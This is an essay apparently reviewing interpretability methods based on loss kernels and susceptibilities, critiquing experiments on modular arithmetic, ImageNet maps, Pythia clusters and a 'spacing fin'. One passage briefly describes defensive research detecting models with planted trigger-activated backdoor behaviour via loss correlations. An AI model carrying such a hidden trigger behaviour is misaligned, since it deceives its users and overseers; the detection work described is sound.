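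In the third example, the correlation comes from selection. The probe distribution favours weights that keep the training loss low, so draws with a high a tend to have a low b. If the third loss were (a − b)²/2 instead, the correlation would be +0.5, and the network would appear to treat the two photographs alike even though they share no weights.

If the third example contributes h(a + b)²/2 to the average training loss, the correlation is −nβh/(γ + nβh). With the ImageNet settings of nβ = 20 and γ = 4,000, the correlation is only about −0.005 at h = 1 and reaches −0.5 at h = 200. Selection therefore matters mostly for combinations of weights to which the training loss is very sensitive. Raising γ weakens the effect further, but it also brings the kernel closer to plain gradient similarity and so loses the feature that was supposed to make the kernel better.

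### Addition and division modulo 97

Adam and colleagues tested their proposition on a network where they had some idea of the right answer. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97 until it got every training example right. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 = 3. Division reverses multiplication, so 28/25 = 5 because 25 × 5 = 125, which is 28 on this clock. To encourage separate mechanisms, they doubled the vocabulary so that the 5 in addition problems and the 5 in division problems were different symbols with separately learned weights.

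They then ran 30 SGLD walks and computed the loss kernel for 10,000 problems, half of each kind. They kept the draws very close to the trained network by setting γ = 30,000. At that value, the Gaussian alone would typically keep each weight within about 0.006 of its trained value.

Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem were tightly bunched around zero. Covariances within each task were much larger, with a long tail of high values. When Adam and colleagues plotted the problems with correlated ones close together, additions and divisions formed separate clusters. A third, small cluster contained the divisions with a numerator of 0, whose answer is always 0.

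Adam and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.931 for telling the tasks apart. This is the chance that a score ranks a random problem from one task above a random problem from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To get the score, they measured how each problem's loss changed from its value at the trained weights, then reduced these changes to a single axis. They didn't use the covariances, so the AUC doesn't evaluate the kernel.

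The near-zero covariances agree with the prediction for separate mechanisms. But Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a sufficient mechanistic understanding" to say whether this network's addition and division meet the conditions of the proposition. They did not ablate anything or trace how the network does either operation. As the cancellation example shows, overlapping mechanisms might also produce zero covariance. Large covariances between tasks would have counted against the theory if the mechanisms had turned out to be separate, but the test could not have confirmed that the kernel detects separate mechanisms, because nobody knew whether these were separate. Yet a few lines after their acknowledgement, they introduce the ImageNet experiment as following a demonstration that the kernel "can identify ground-truth functional separation".

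### Could the vocabularies alone produce the split?

Doubling the vocabulary gave each task its own input and output weights. These private weights could produce low covariances between tasks whatever the middle layers do. Suppose the private weights account for nine tenths of the variance of each problem's loss and the middle layers for one tenth. R would then be only 0.1 even if the middle layers treated an addition problem and a division problem identically. Two addition problems, by contrast, share the addition output weights. The network converts its scores for all possible answers into probabilities that add up to 1, so the loss on any addition problem depends on the score of every addition answer, right or wrong.

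The private weights could also change what the network learns. Researchers who study multilingual language models have tested this by duplicating the vocabulary of English and training one model on both copies. These cloned languages have the same grammar, meanings and statistics, and differ only in their symbols.

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models in this way, with 85 million weights excluding those for the vocabulary. When they split the training text evenly between the copies, the model predicted text worse than a model trained on one copy with half as much text. They also compared the model's gradients on the same passages in both copies, and the average cosine was 0.07. When one copy made up 90% of the training text, the cosine rose to 0.53. So with balanced data, separate vocabularies can make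 gradients nearly orthogonal even when the two tasks are the same, but they don't always do so.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, went further and tested whether the model uses what it learned in one copy of English when it works in the other. They invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each copy. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the facts and estimated how much one appearance in the other copy helped, compared with one appearance in the same copy as the question. In some runs they tied part of each word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent it, to that of its twin in the other copy.

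| How the two copies' embeddings were related | Value of an appearance in the other copy |
| --- | --- |
| Separate, 360 million weights | −2.6% |
| Separate, 7 billion weights | −1.5% |
| 20% tied together | 8.6% |
| 50% tied together | 82.7% |
| Identical at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |

With separate symbols, the models learned almost nothing about one copy's facts from the other (the negative values are noise around zero). This is much stronger evidence than a gradient cosine, because Gaber and colleagues changed the training data and then observed which facts the models had learned. But the evidence is about facts in language models, and a two-layer network that does arithmetic may behave differently.

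If the arithmetic network resembles these models, it may well have learned two separate mechanisms, as Adam and colleagues hoped. But it would have done so because the two operations have different symbols, and two copies of addition with different symbols would have separated just as well. The experiment would then not be evidence that the kernel detects the difference between adding and dividing.

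Addition and division may not be very different for such a network. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 on the 97-hour clock. For example, 25 is 5² and 28 is 5³. To divide 28 by 25, we subtract the exponents, 3 − 2 = 1, and get 5¹ = 5. So once the numbers are converted to exponents, division is subtraction on a 96-hour clock. With separate vocabularies, the network could convert the numbers in its private weights and run something like the same clock arithmetic for both tasks in the middle.

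There is some evidence that networks can reuse their middle layers in this way. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports experiments in which parts of a network trained on one operation were frozen and the rest was trained on another. The layers from an addition network helped a new network learn multiplication, and vice versa, but the transferred embeddings hindered learning. The paper tentatively suggests that multiplication needs its own representation of the numbers but might be able to use the same algorithm as addition.

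The map fits two explanations of the small third cluster. Zero has no exponent, since no power of 5 is 0, so a network that divides by subtracting exponents would have to handle 0/b some other way. That would explain the cluster. But the 0/b problems also all have the same first symbol and the same answer, so they share more private weights than most divisions do, which could also explain it.

Xu's results suggest that vocabulary probably doesn't fully explain the similarity between gradients. Addition and multiplication used the same input symbols, but gradients were still much more alike within a task than between tasks. The separate output stages may account for part of that gap.

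Two controls would help test whether the split comes from the operations or from their separate vocabularies. One is to train the same network on two copies of addition with separate vocabularies. If the kernel splits the copies as cleanly as it split addition from division, the difference in symbols is enough to explain the original result. The other is to train on addition and division with one set of numbers and a symbol for the operation, and check whether the kernel still separates them. Adam and colleagues report neither control, though both would take little compute for a network this small. Until someone runs them, I think the vocabulary explanation is at least as likely as the intended one.

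### The same problem in brain research

Neuroscientists have argued for years about a similar inference. They record activity in several parts of the brain, calculate which signals rise and fall together, and call the result functional connectivity. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, object that researchers regularly treat these correlations as evidence that one region influences another. A third region that drives both would produce the same correlation. Since a recording covers a tiny fraction of the neurons, the possible common inputs that go unrecorded far outnumber the recorded signals. Better statistics and more subjects don't solve this. Mehler and Kording cite a simulation in which hiding 20% of the neurons lowered the quality of the reconstructed connections from 100% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

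One advantage of a loss kernel is that the researcher knows the common input, which is the disturbance she applied to the weights. She could save every draw of it. Mehler and Kording expect these methods to do better on engineered systems that researchers can record completely, and a neural network is such a system.

But saving the draws would help less than it seems. Inception-v1 has millions of weights and Adam and colleagues used only 7,500 draws, so infinitely many solutions to a regression of the losses on the weights would fit equally well. Checking one weight at a time wouldn't work either. In the selection example, the animal's loss correlates with a at −0.5, even though a has no effect on it.

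The closer parallel is with experiments that do intervene on the brain. Mehler and Kording point out that drugs and electrical stimulation typically disturb many neurons at once. The disturbance causes the effect, but it's hard to say through which path. The same is true when we disturb all of a network's weights.

Their warning about Simpson's paradox also applies here. They imagine a brain with two states. Within each state, neuron A excites neuron B, so their activity rises and falls together. But one state has high activity in A and low activity in B, and the other has the reverse, so the pooled data show a negative correlation. Pooling separate SGLD walks could have the same effect. For example, the coat's losses might be 1, 2 and 3 on one walk while the animal's are 5, 6 and 7, with the values swapped on another walk. R would then be 1 within each walk but −0.71 when the two are pooled.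 Adam and colleagues pool all their walks around a single mean. Computing R separately for each walk would show whether this is a problem, and it would need almost no extra computation because the losses are already on disk.

Mehler and Kording attribute part of the problem to terminology. "Connectivity", "flow" and "effective" suggest causes to ordinary readers, but the methods they describe compute correlations. They prefer the term "interregional signal correlations". The loss kernel paper's usual term for a high covariance, "functional coupling", has a similar problem because it sounds like a physical link between two things.

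Other researchers already cite a stronger version of the claim. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use loss correlations to flag inputs that a model handles abnormally. They want a measure of whether two inputs engage the same internal mechanisms, and write that influence functions "provide exactly this". In support, they cite the arithmetic test as demonstrating that the measure captures reliance on "distinct computational circuits", which Adam and colleagues had said they couldn't establish.

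Keenan and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence than the one they cite. They mostly study models with a planted second behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They therefore know that the output on triggered inputs has an unusual cause, and the losses on those inputs do correlate less with the losses on ordinary ones. This is enough for a good detector, which only needs abnormal inputs to have lower correlations than normal ones most of the time. It can work even if some pairs with a high R have nothing in common except an output weight. Mehler and Kording allow for this kind of use, noting that a correlation in brain activity can serve as a biomarker, a measurable sign of an illness, even if it has no causal meaning.

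## How correlational maps are drawn and what distorts them

A loss kernel for 10,000 photographs covers about 50 million pairs, too many to read one by one. To find patterns, researchers usually turn the kernel into a picture or sort the inputs into clusters. The resulting correlational map puts inputs near each other when their functional correlations or susceptibilities are similar. Drawing the map discards most of the data, and what remains also depends on how the researchers sampled the weights.

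### From a table to a picture

Adam and colleagues first turn each correlation into a distance:

d(z, z′) = 1 − R(z, z′)

Two inputs are 0 apart if their losses are perfectly correlated, 1 apart if they are uncorrelated, and 2 apart if they are perfectly anticorrelated. In the four-draw example, where R was 0.89, the coat and the animal are 0.11 apart.

When distance is measured as 1 − R, two photographs can be farther apart than the sum of their distances from a third, which is impossible on a ruler. Suppose the loss on the coat depends on one weight, the loss on a teapot depends on another, and the loss on a third photograph depends equally on both. If the two weights vary independently and by the same amount, the third photograph has an R of 0.71 with each of the others, so its distance from each is 0.29. Those distances add up to 0.58, but the coat and the teapot have an R of 0, so they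 are 1 apart. A map can therefore run smoothly from coats to teapots through photographs correlated with both, even though coats and teapots are uncorrelated with each other.

The picture usually comes from UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018) as a faster alternative to the older t-SNE. UMAP links each input to its nearest neighbours to form a nearest-neighbour graph. It then lays out the graph in two or three dimensions by pulling linked points together and pushing other points apart.

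In UMAP, the exact strength of the links between neighbours seems to matter little beyond which points are linked, although in principle closer neighbours attract each other more strongly. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) shows that what the algorithm optimises in practice differs significantly from its stated objective. In the best layout, the similarities are typically close to binary, so two points are either near or not.

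The map mostly records which inputs are each other's neighbours. With 30 neighbours per image, at most 300,000 of the 50 million pairs, or 0.6%, would contribute a link. An image whose highest correlation is 0.05 gets as many neighbours as one whose highest is 0.8. Negative correlations disappear, since a pair with an R of −0.9 is left unlinked, just like a pair with an R of 0.

### A map of ImageNet

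Adam and colleagues drew such a map for Inception-v1 and coloured each of the 10,000 photographs by its label's position in WordNet. Animals are mostly on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds, insects, musical instruments and vehicles each have their own region.

To check this impression, they took the 30 images most correlated with each photograph, its neighbours, leaving out any with the same label. They counted how often the photograph's label and a neighbour's label shared an ancestor at a given level of WordNet, and divided by how often random pairs do, to get a ratio called lift. If 30% of neighbouring pairs and 10% of random pairs share an ancestor at some level, the lift there is 3.

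Lift was above 1, so neighbours shared ancestors more often than expected by chance. It was higher for photographs with very specific labels, and it peaked at the middle levels of the hierarchy. (Almost any two labels share an ancestor near the top, and few labels have close relatives near the bottom.) Lift is computed from R rather than from positions in the picture, so UMAP can't have distorted it.

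The structure also depends on training, since the photographs and the architecture alone do not produce it. After Adam and colleagues removed links between images with the same label, the kernel of an untrained Inception-v1 had almost no structure, apart from a few outliers that they did not explain. After 710 training steps, animals had begun to separate from objects. Dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and the map had settled by step 5,298.

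Agreement with WordNet shows that the kernel picks up something the network learned. It is weaker evidence that the network contains anything like the WordNet hierarchy, because Inception-v1 was trained on labels from WordNet and photographs of related things look alike. Two terriers, for example, have similar fur and ears and often stand on similar lawns, so a network that only compared textures might also produce a good deal of lift.

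A map scored against a taxonomy also gets no credit for finding anything new. Under WordNet, matching the fur coat with the furry animals counts as a mistake, because the coat is clothing and the animals are living things. But that match is more useful than another pair of terriers to somebody looking for a fur detector.

### Clustering 780,000 tokens

Gordon and colleagues also drew a UMAP picture of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, but call its role "purely illustrative" and base their claims on a clustering method that doesn't use it. They took 60,000 token sequences from each of 13 text collections, including code, court opinions, scientific papers and emails. Each of the 780,000 sequences ends in a token to be predicted and has 32 susceptibilities, one per component.

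They gave every component's values the same mean and spread, and then subtracted each token's own average across the components. Without the second step, variation common to all the tokens would have dominated the distances. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, and looked for groups with low conductance:

conductance(S) = (strength of links leaving S) / (strength of all links attached to members of S)

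A link inside S counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. If S covers more than half the graph, the denominator uses the tokens outside S instead. For example, if the links attached to S total 1,000 and those leading out of it total 50, the conductance is 0.05. For a random set of tokens, nearly every link leads out, so the conductance is close to 1.

Nobody can check every possible group, so the search works outwards from one token at a time:

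1. Pick a token at random and start a random walk along the links, with a small chance at each step of jumping back to the start.
2. Rank the other tokens by how often the walk visits them, adjusted for their number of links.
3. Go down the ranking and cut it where the tokens so far have the lowest conductance.
4. Keep the group unless it has fewer than 20 tokens or includes more than 99% of those the walk reached.
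5. Set aside the tokens dealt with, and repeat until fewer than 0.1% are left.

Judging by the early steps of the search, the 99% rule exists because most tokens belong to one dense mass with no natural edge. The search first removes large pieces of this mass, then finds the smaller groups around it. It found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, which leaves about a third of the tokens in no cluster.

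Many of the clusters separate different uses of one token. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different clusters, as are full stops in decimal numbers and full stops that end sentences. Other clusters group different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write the cluster descriptions, then reviewed them by hand. In a random sample of 30 clusters, they judged that most had a single theme covering more than 90% of their examples.

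They compared the clusters with sparse-autoencoder features from Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if its activation on the predicted token was in the top 10% for the surrounding text in at least 80% of the examples checked. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The search covered nearly 100,000 features, 32,768 in each of three layers, so some matches could be due to chance. But most matching features were active on fewer than 5% of the tokens in other clusters, which chance alone would not explain.

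Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 50.8%. Several features can be active on one token, but a token belongs to at most one cluster. Without a baseline, it's also hard to judge whether half is a lot. If sorting the tokens by spelling and preceding word produced groups that matched just as often, the match rate would be weak evidence about susceptibilities. The match is also between two ways of describing a model's behaviour on text, neither of which involves ablation.

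The clusters also hold together in larger models. Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities of the same tokens in five other Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. The conductance of the original clusters in the new graphs was well below 1 in every model. Clustering the tokens from scratch in each larger model gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, most of them for patterns already found in Pythia-14M. These results make it unlikely that the clusters are an artifact of one small network or one sampling run.

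### Correlations from the output weights

Noise in the output weights makes the losses on photographs with the same label correlate, which is why ten SGLD steps recovered every label from an untrained network. In such a network, the signals that reach the last layer are much the same for every photograph, so noise in the weights for "goldfish" moves the goldfish score by about the same amount on all of them. If the score rises by 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.1 on photographs labelled "goldfish" but rises by only about 0.0001 on the others, because each of the 1,000 labels has a probability of roughly one in a thousand. SGLD adds different noise to each label's weights at each step, so after ten steps the photographs with a given label share a nearly identical list of ten losses that differs from every other label's.

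This would group all the goldfish together on a map whether or not the network had learned anything about fish. To counter this, Adam and colleagues delete links between images with the same label before UMAP draws the map. Two goldfish can still end up side by side, but only through their links to other images. Comparison with an untrained network is the right check, and the map passes it.

Neither the deletion nor the check rules out a related effect. A trained network may give some probability to "wire-haired fox terrier" on photographs of other terriers. Noise that raises the fox terrier score takes probability away from the correct label on all of them, so their losses rise together. The deletion doesn't remove the links between these photographs because they have different labels, and an untrained network wouldn't show the effect because it doesn't confuse terriers with each other.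 Some of the dog region could come from this effect. Freezing the output weights during sampling would remove it, and Adam and colleagues note that methods based on gradients or activations often leave those weights out for a similar reason.

### Colour at one setting, meaning at another

As γ rises, the ImageNet map shifts from grouping images by colour to grouping them by meaning, just as the lists of correlated partners do. To measure this, Adam and colleagues averaged the red, green and blue values of each image, sorted the images into colour groups and computed a lift for colour as they had for WordNet. At γ = 100, blue images had noticeably low correlations with orange ones, but at γ = 1,300 such patterns had mostly faded.

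Both maps are valid descriptions of the same trained network. One shows which images the network gets worse at together when its weights change a lot, and the other shows this for small changes.

Adam and colleagues have a better check, which doesn't use the labels. They used CKA, the measure of overall agreement between two tables, to compare kernels computed at different values of γ, and CKA was close to 1 when γ was high. So the exact choice of γ hardly matters in that range. But we should expect this even if sampling the low-loss region adds nothing, since the kernel approaches plain gradient similarity at high γ. Computing gradient similarity for the same 10,000 images and comparing the neighbour lists would show how much the sampling contributes.

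### Too few draws

Choosing nearest neighbours means choosing the largest of many noisy estimates. Suppose the true correlation between every two images were zero, and we estimated R from 100 independent draws. Each estimate would typically be off by about 0.1, but the largest of an image's 9,999 estimates would be around 0.37, and UMAP would still link the image to the one that produced it. With 7,500 independent draws, the largest would be about 0.04. The ImageNet kernel is somewhere between these cases, because its 7,500 draws aren't independent.

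Adam and colleagues found that the quality of the correlations depends significantly on the number of draws. They tracked the CKA between the kernel at each stage of sampling and the final kernel, and it converged faster when γ was higher. However noisy the final kernel is, this curve must end at 1, because its last point compares that kernel with itself. A stricter check would be to split the 15 walks into two sets, compute a kernel from each, and count how many of an image's 30 nearest neighbours appear in both.

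The Pythia-14M susceptibilities come from four walks of 100 draws each, taken 55 steps apart to make them less alike. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder as models grow, which might partly explain why they found fewer clusters in larger models.

### What two dimensions can't hold

Drawing correlations on a flat map can distort them, even if the correlations themselves are free of error. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from each other. If five photographs all have an R of 0.5 with one another, any flat map must place some pairs closer together than others.

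Biologists have argued about this for years, because they use UMAP to draw maps of cells according to which genes are active in each. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured the damage on several such datasets:

- **Neighbours.** They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the flat map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common, was above 0.7. If 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same, it would be 0.70.
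- **Relations between groups.** They ranked the types of cell by how close each was to the others. The ranking on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the ranking in the original data.
- **Distances.** In groups of cells that were all about equally far apart, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold.

Chari and Pachter also cite a mathematical result that, in the worst case, keeping every distance among 10,000 points within 20% of its true value takes at least 1,842 dimensions. Points that already lie on a plane need only two. But they conclude that two-dimensional maps are counterproductive even for exploration.

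Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, disagree with Chari and Pachter. Chari and Pachter had built a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant, and it scored about as well as UMAP on their measures. Lause and colleagues reproduced those scores but objected that the measures capture only how well distances are preserved. They instead checked whether a cell's neighbours on the map were of the same type, which was true more than 90% of the time for UMAP and t-SNE and less than 62% for the elephant. The maps did lose most of a cell's true neighbours, as Chari and Pachter had found, preserving fewer than 40% of them, but the replacements usually came from nearby and were of the right type.

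I think both sides are right about what they measured, and their results are compatible for a loss kernel. The photographs around the fur coat on a map are probably of the right sort, but the particular animal next to it may not be among its most correlated images, so anyone studying that pair should look up R in the table. Lause and colleagues similarly recommend forming hypotheses from the map and validating them in the original data.

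The layout of whole regions is less reliable. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that UMAP is known to exaggerate differences between clusters and show paths that don't exist, and presents a tool for showing these distortions on the map itself. On the ImageNet map, the table supports the split between animals and objects, since it shows matching blocks when sorted by WordNet. The position of fruit and vegetables between them would need a separate check, such as comparing their average R with animals to their average R with objects.

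Even the number of groups can depend on the method. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), UMAP sorted human genetic data into large clusters such as East Asian, European and African. On the same data, t-SNE produced smaller clusters, some of them single families. Neither picture is false, but each would give a reader a different idea of what the data contain.

### Do the draws stay at low loss?

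Proponents say these methods compare inputs across weight settings that do almost as well as the trained one. In Pythia-1B, the usual draws didn't stay among such settings. To measure how far they strayed, Ji and colleagues disturbed five single components and the whole network, using two walks of 160 steps for each at each of four stages of training. They counted a walk as staying close if the model's predictions at its end were nearly unchanged and no group of weights had moved by more than half its typical size.

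| Settings | Typical movement, relative to the size of the weights | Walks that stayed close | Whole-model loss on closing brackets (1.38 before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, small steps | 2.96 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, large steps | 6.88 times | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very weak pull to the trained weights | 4.76 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

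The loss of 10.56 is close to the 10.83 that a model would get by guessing evenly among all 50,304 tokens. Ji and colleagues explain that the loss fell to 0.81 in the other case because SGLD's gradient steps had in effect trained the model further on the small batch of text that guided the walk. The model's predictions had still changed a great deal, so a low loss on that batch doesn't mean the model is behaving as before.

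A stronger pull doesn't make the idea work, because then only the Gaussian factor shapes the draws. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their size would require a γ of around 700,000.

This is a problem for the Pythia maps in particular. Gordon and colleagues used γ = 300 for all six models, including one with 1.4 billion weights. Under the Gaussian factor alone, each weight would then stray by about 0.058, while the figures from Ji and colleagues imply that a typical weight in Pythia-1B is only about 0.024. The result doesn't carry over directly, because Gordon and colleagues used different settings for β and a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight. Still, the draws behind these maps may not have stayed at low loss, and the loss would have to be measured to find out.

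For ImageNet the corresponding figure is 0.016, and whether that is small depends on the weights of Inception-v1. Checking would take almost no extra work, because Adam and colleagues recorded the loss on all 10,000 images at every draw. If the average loss stays close to its original value throughout, the map describes networks that still work about as well as the original. These are validation images, so further training on the images that guide the walk couldn't hide damage to the network as easily as it did in Pythia-1B.

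If the draws did drift away from the set of good solutions around the trained network, the clusters would still be real patterns in how damaged copies of the model fail, and they might be useful. But we would no longer have support for the claim that the clusters reflect that set, which is what singular learning theory is supposed to contribute.

There is some evidence that the training loss shapes the map of Pythia-14M, the smallest model. Gordon and colleagues repeated their analysis with nβ = 0, which removes the training loss from the probe distribution and leaves only Gaussian noise. They found 288 clusters instead of 510, with an average of 567 tokens instead of 976. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. The components also responded more alike, with a single pattern accounting for 87% of the variance in the susceptibilities, up from 71%. However,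 these differences don't show that the draws had a low loss.

### Clusters that come from the text

Even if the draws are good, the table is accurate and the clusters are real, the clusters may reflect the text more than the network. Gordon and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two influences, starting from the patterns, or modes, in the text.

They illustrate modes with three contexts that all end in a full stop. One is always followed by a capitalised word, one always by a newline, and one by either. With even odds in the last case, the probabilities are:

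| Context | Capitalised word next | Newline next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers a capital | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers a newline | 0 | 1 |
| Either | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks such a table into modes, each pairing a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens. This table has two modes. The first is uniform and reflects the fact that all three contexts lead to one of these two continuations. The second is a contrast, with positive values for the first context and for capitals, and negative values for the second context and for newlines. The "either" context is zero in this mode because it doesn't help tell the two cases apart.

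A token's propensity in its context is the context's value in one mode multiplied by the token's value in the same or another mode, and it depends only on the text. For the contrast, a capital after the first context has a positive propensity, a newline there has a negative one, and any token after "either" has zero.

Wang and Murfet describe susceptibilities as a form of linear response theory. Linearity means that we can split a small shift in the training data into modes and add up the responses:

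χ(xy) = Σ s_αβ(xy) × χ_αβ − constant

Here χ(xy) is the list of susceptibilities for token y in context x, and s_αβ(xy) is the token's propensity for context pattern α and continuation pattern β. The last factor, χ_αβ, is the response of the network's components to that pair of patterns. It depends on the network but is the same for every token.

Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons, such as "will" and "must" after "she", have similar propensities for the main modes. Their sums are therefore similar too, whatever the values of χ_αβ. A network that handles these verbs with a single attention head would place "will" near "must", and so would a network that spreads the work over ten heads.

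The phrase "whatever the model" needs qualification. Two different sequences never have the same propensities for every mode, because the full list of propensities identifies the sequence. They can agree on the main modes and differ on minor ones. In that case, their susceptibilities are close only if the network responds weakly to the minor modes, which is probably true of many networks but depends on the network rather than the text.

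The formula also shows where a map carries information about the model. Two tokens end up apart only if the network responds to some difference between them. For example, both of Gordon and colleagues' runs used the same text, so the propensities were the same, but opening and closing quotation marks separated only when the training loss shaped the draws. The separation therefore depended on the network's response to disturbance as well as on differences in the text.

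Agreement between models is harder to interpret. All the Pythia models learned from the same collection of text, so we would expect a cluster from the smallest to remain a cluster in the largest if both learned the pattern behind it. We would also expect it to match the autoencoder features, since they come from a Pythia model too. A cluster of modal verbs that appears in six models and matches a feature is good evidence that these models respond to modal verbs, but each model could do so with a different set of components.

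## How to turn a cluster into a testable causal hypothesis

To find out which components produce a cluster and what they compute, a researcher has to propose a mechanism and decide which experimental result would count against it.

### What the hypothesis has to specify

Somebody who sees the fur coat surrounded by furry animals might propose that Inception-v1 detects fur. As it stands, almost any result would fit this idea. If ablating a group of neurons damaged the model's answer on the coat but not on the animal, its defenders could reply that other neurons detect fur on animals. A testable version needs more detail (the numbers here are invented):

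| Part of the hypothesis | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs covered | Photographs of furry clothes and furry animals |
| Quantity computed | How much of the picture has the texture of fur |
| Components | A listed group of neurons in one middle layer |
| Intervention | Replace the group's output with its average over all photographs |
| Direction and size of the effect | The loss rises by at least 0.5 on furry photographs and by less than 0.1 on smooth ones |
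| Rival explanations | The neurons respond to blurred edges, or to the colour brown |
| Refuting result | The loss rises as much on smooth photographs as on furry ones |

The hypothesis should state how large an effect it predicts, because almost any ablation changes the loss a little. It should also name rival explanations. Blurred edges and the color brown are common in photographs of fur and could explain the effect instead, so the photographs without fur should include some blurred and some brown ones.

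*Searching for What Matters* (2026) uses a similar format to test how well software can find causes in data. The benchmark has 351 causal rules planted in large artificial tables about subjects such as shopping and health. Each hypothesis must include the variables, the form of the relationship, its direction, its size and the conditions under which it holds. For example, a hypothesis might be that going more than 47 days without a purchase makes customers six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator checks each hypothesis by intervening on the hidden model that generated the table.

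When variables were ranked by their correlation with the outcome, practically none of the resulting hypotheses passed (precision 0.00), partly because a correlation doesn't supply the conditions or size of an effect. The best system, an AI agent that queries the data repeatedly, reached a precision of 0.47. It missed 172 of the planted rules, and for 119 of those (69%) it had found a relevant variable but got the form or the size wrong. The test used tables rather than neural networks, but the same difficulty seems likely with clusters, because a cluster shows at best which property of the inputs matters.

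### The spacing fin

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a cluster that makes a good worked example. They studied a language model with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no feed-forward blocks. They computed the susceptibilities of all 16 heads for 260,000 tokens and plotted them with UMAP at four points in training.

The finished map is long and thin. A token's position along its length mostly reflects the token's average susceptibility across the heads, and this one pattern accounts for 95% of the variance. The map also shows the induction circuit, which researchers already knew about. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier, the circuit predicts "cat" after "the". As the circuit formed, the map grew thicker and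 the tokens that the circuit helps to predict moved to one side.

Wang and colleagues then looked for other large changes that might reveal an unknown structure. The most obvious one involved spacing tokens, which are spaces, newlines, tabs and the like:

- Near the beginning of training, they were spread evenly along the body.
- By step 9,000, some had broken away and formed a separate cluster.
- By step 17,500, this cluster had rejoined the body at the tail end.
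- By the last checkpoint, at step 49,900, it had joined on the other side too and stuck out like a fin.

The fin consists of tokens that follow other spacing tokens. Those near the body follow only a few, and the number rises on average towards the rim. The longest run in the data is 665 tokens. Wang and Murfet add that the token being predicted is a space on one side of the fin and a newline on the other, and that runs get shorter towards the body on both sides.

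The fin appears across UMAP settings and in all four models that Wang and colleagues examined. They varied the number of neighbours that UMAP uses from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000, and ignored anything that didn't appear in every picture. The three models they added to the original were trained from different starting weights on the same kind of text in a different order. The cluster broke away from the body before rejoining it in only two of the four models, including the original, and Wang and colleagues don't know why the models differ. A hypothesis about the fin therefore shouldn't depend on the break.

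They suggest that the model develops some structure, possibly spread over many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them, but state that they "lack a complete mechanistic explanation" of how it works. The abstract more boldly describes the fin as "dedicated to counting space tokens".

The map shows that susceptibilities change with the number of preceding spaces. Anything else that increases with this number would put the tokens in the same order, so the map doesn't establish that the model computes the number. Similarly, sorting schoolchildren by shoe size also roughly sorts them by reading ability, because both increase with age.

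### Other explanations for the order

#### Copying

The model may predict another space only because the last few tokens were spaces. A longer run gives it more spaces to copy from, so its response could strengthen steadily even if it isn't counting them.

The colours on the map don't rule this out. The fin has the colour for spacing rather than the one for induction, but Wang and colleagues' definition of an induction pattern excludes spaces and newlines, so a run of spaces couldn't get the induction colour even if the induction heads were copying it.

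Wang and Murfet found that adding long runs of "}" to the training text produced a similar fin for brackets, so the structure isn't specific to spaces. This is consistent with copying, but also with a mechanism that counts repeats of any token.

#### Position in the text

The model processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a space that follows 665 others must come late in the text, while a space that follows one other can come anywhere. Baker and colleagues, who studied the same model, found that susceptibilities tend to rise with the number of preceding tokens, especially in six of the second-layer heads, though they don't have a full explanation. The fin might therefore be ordered partly by position.

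#### The same next token

Nearly all the tokens in the fin are spaces or newlines. Any disturbance that makes the model less likely to predict a space raises the loss on all the spaces together, which could explain why they form a group.

This doesn't explain the order by itself, but it might if the model also becomes more certain of the next space as a run gets longer. Suppose a disturbance raises the model's score for "space" by 0.1. The loss on that space falls by about 0.05 if its probability was 0.5, but by only about 0.001 if its probability was 0.99. So once another space is nearly certain, small disturbances hardly change its loss, and each head's susceptibility settles at a fixed value. As the run got longer, the tokens would move steadily towards the point on the map given by those values, even if the model wasn't counting spaces.

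Baker and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They found very little correlation between susceptibilities and losses over tokens in general, though they don't report the correlation for runs of spaces. They also found that one token can have two distinct groups of susceptibilities, so the next token alone doesn't determine a token's place on the map. In scientific papers, for example, the token "to" has positive susceptibilities in one head when it is an English word and negative ones when it is part of a typesetting command.

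### Inputs that would separate the explanations

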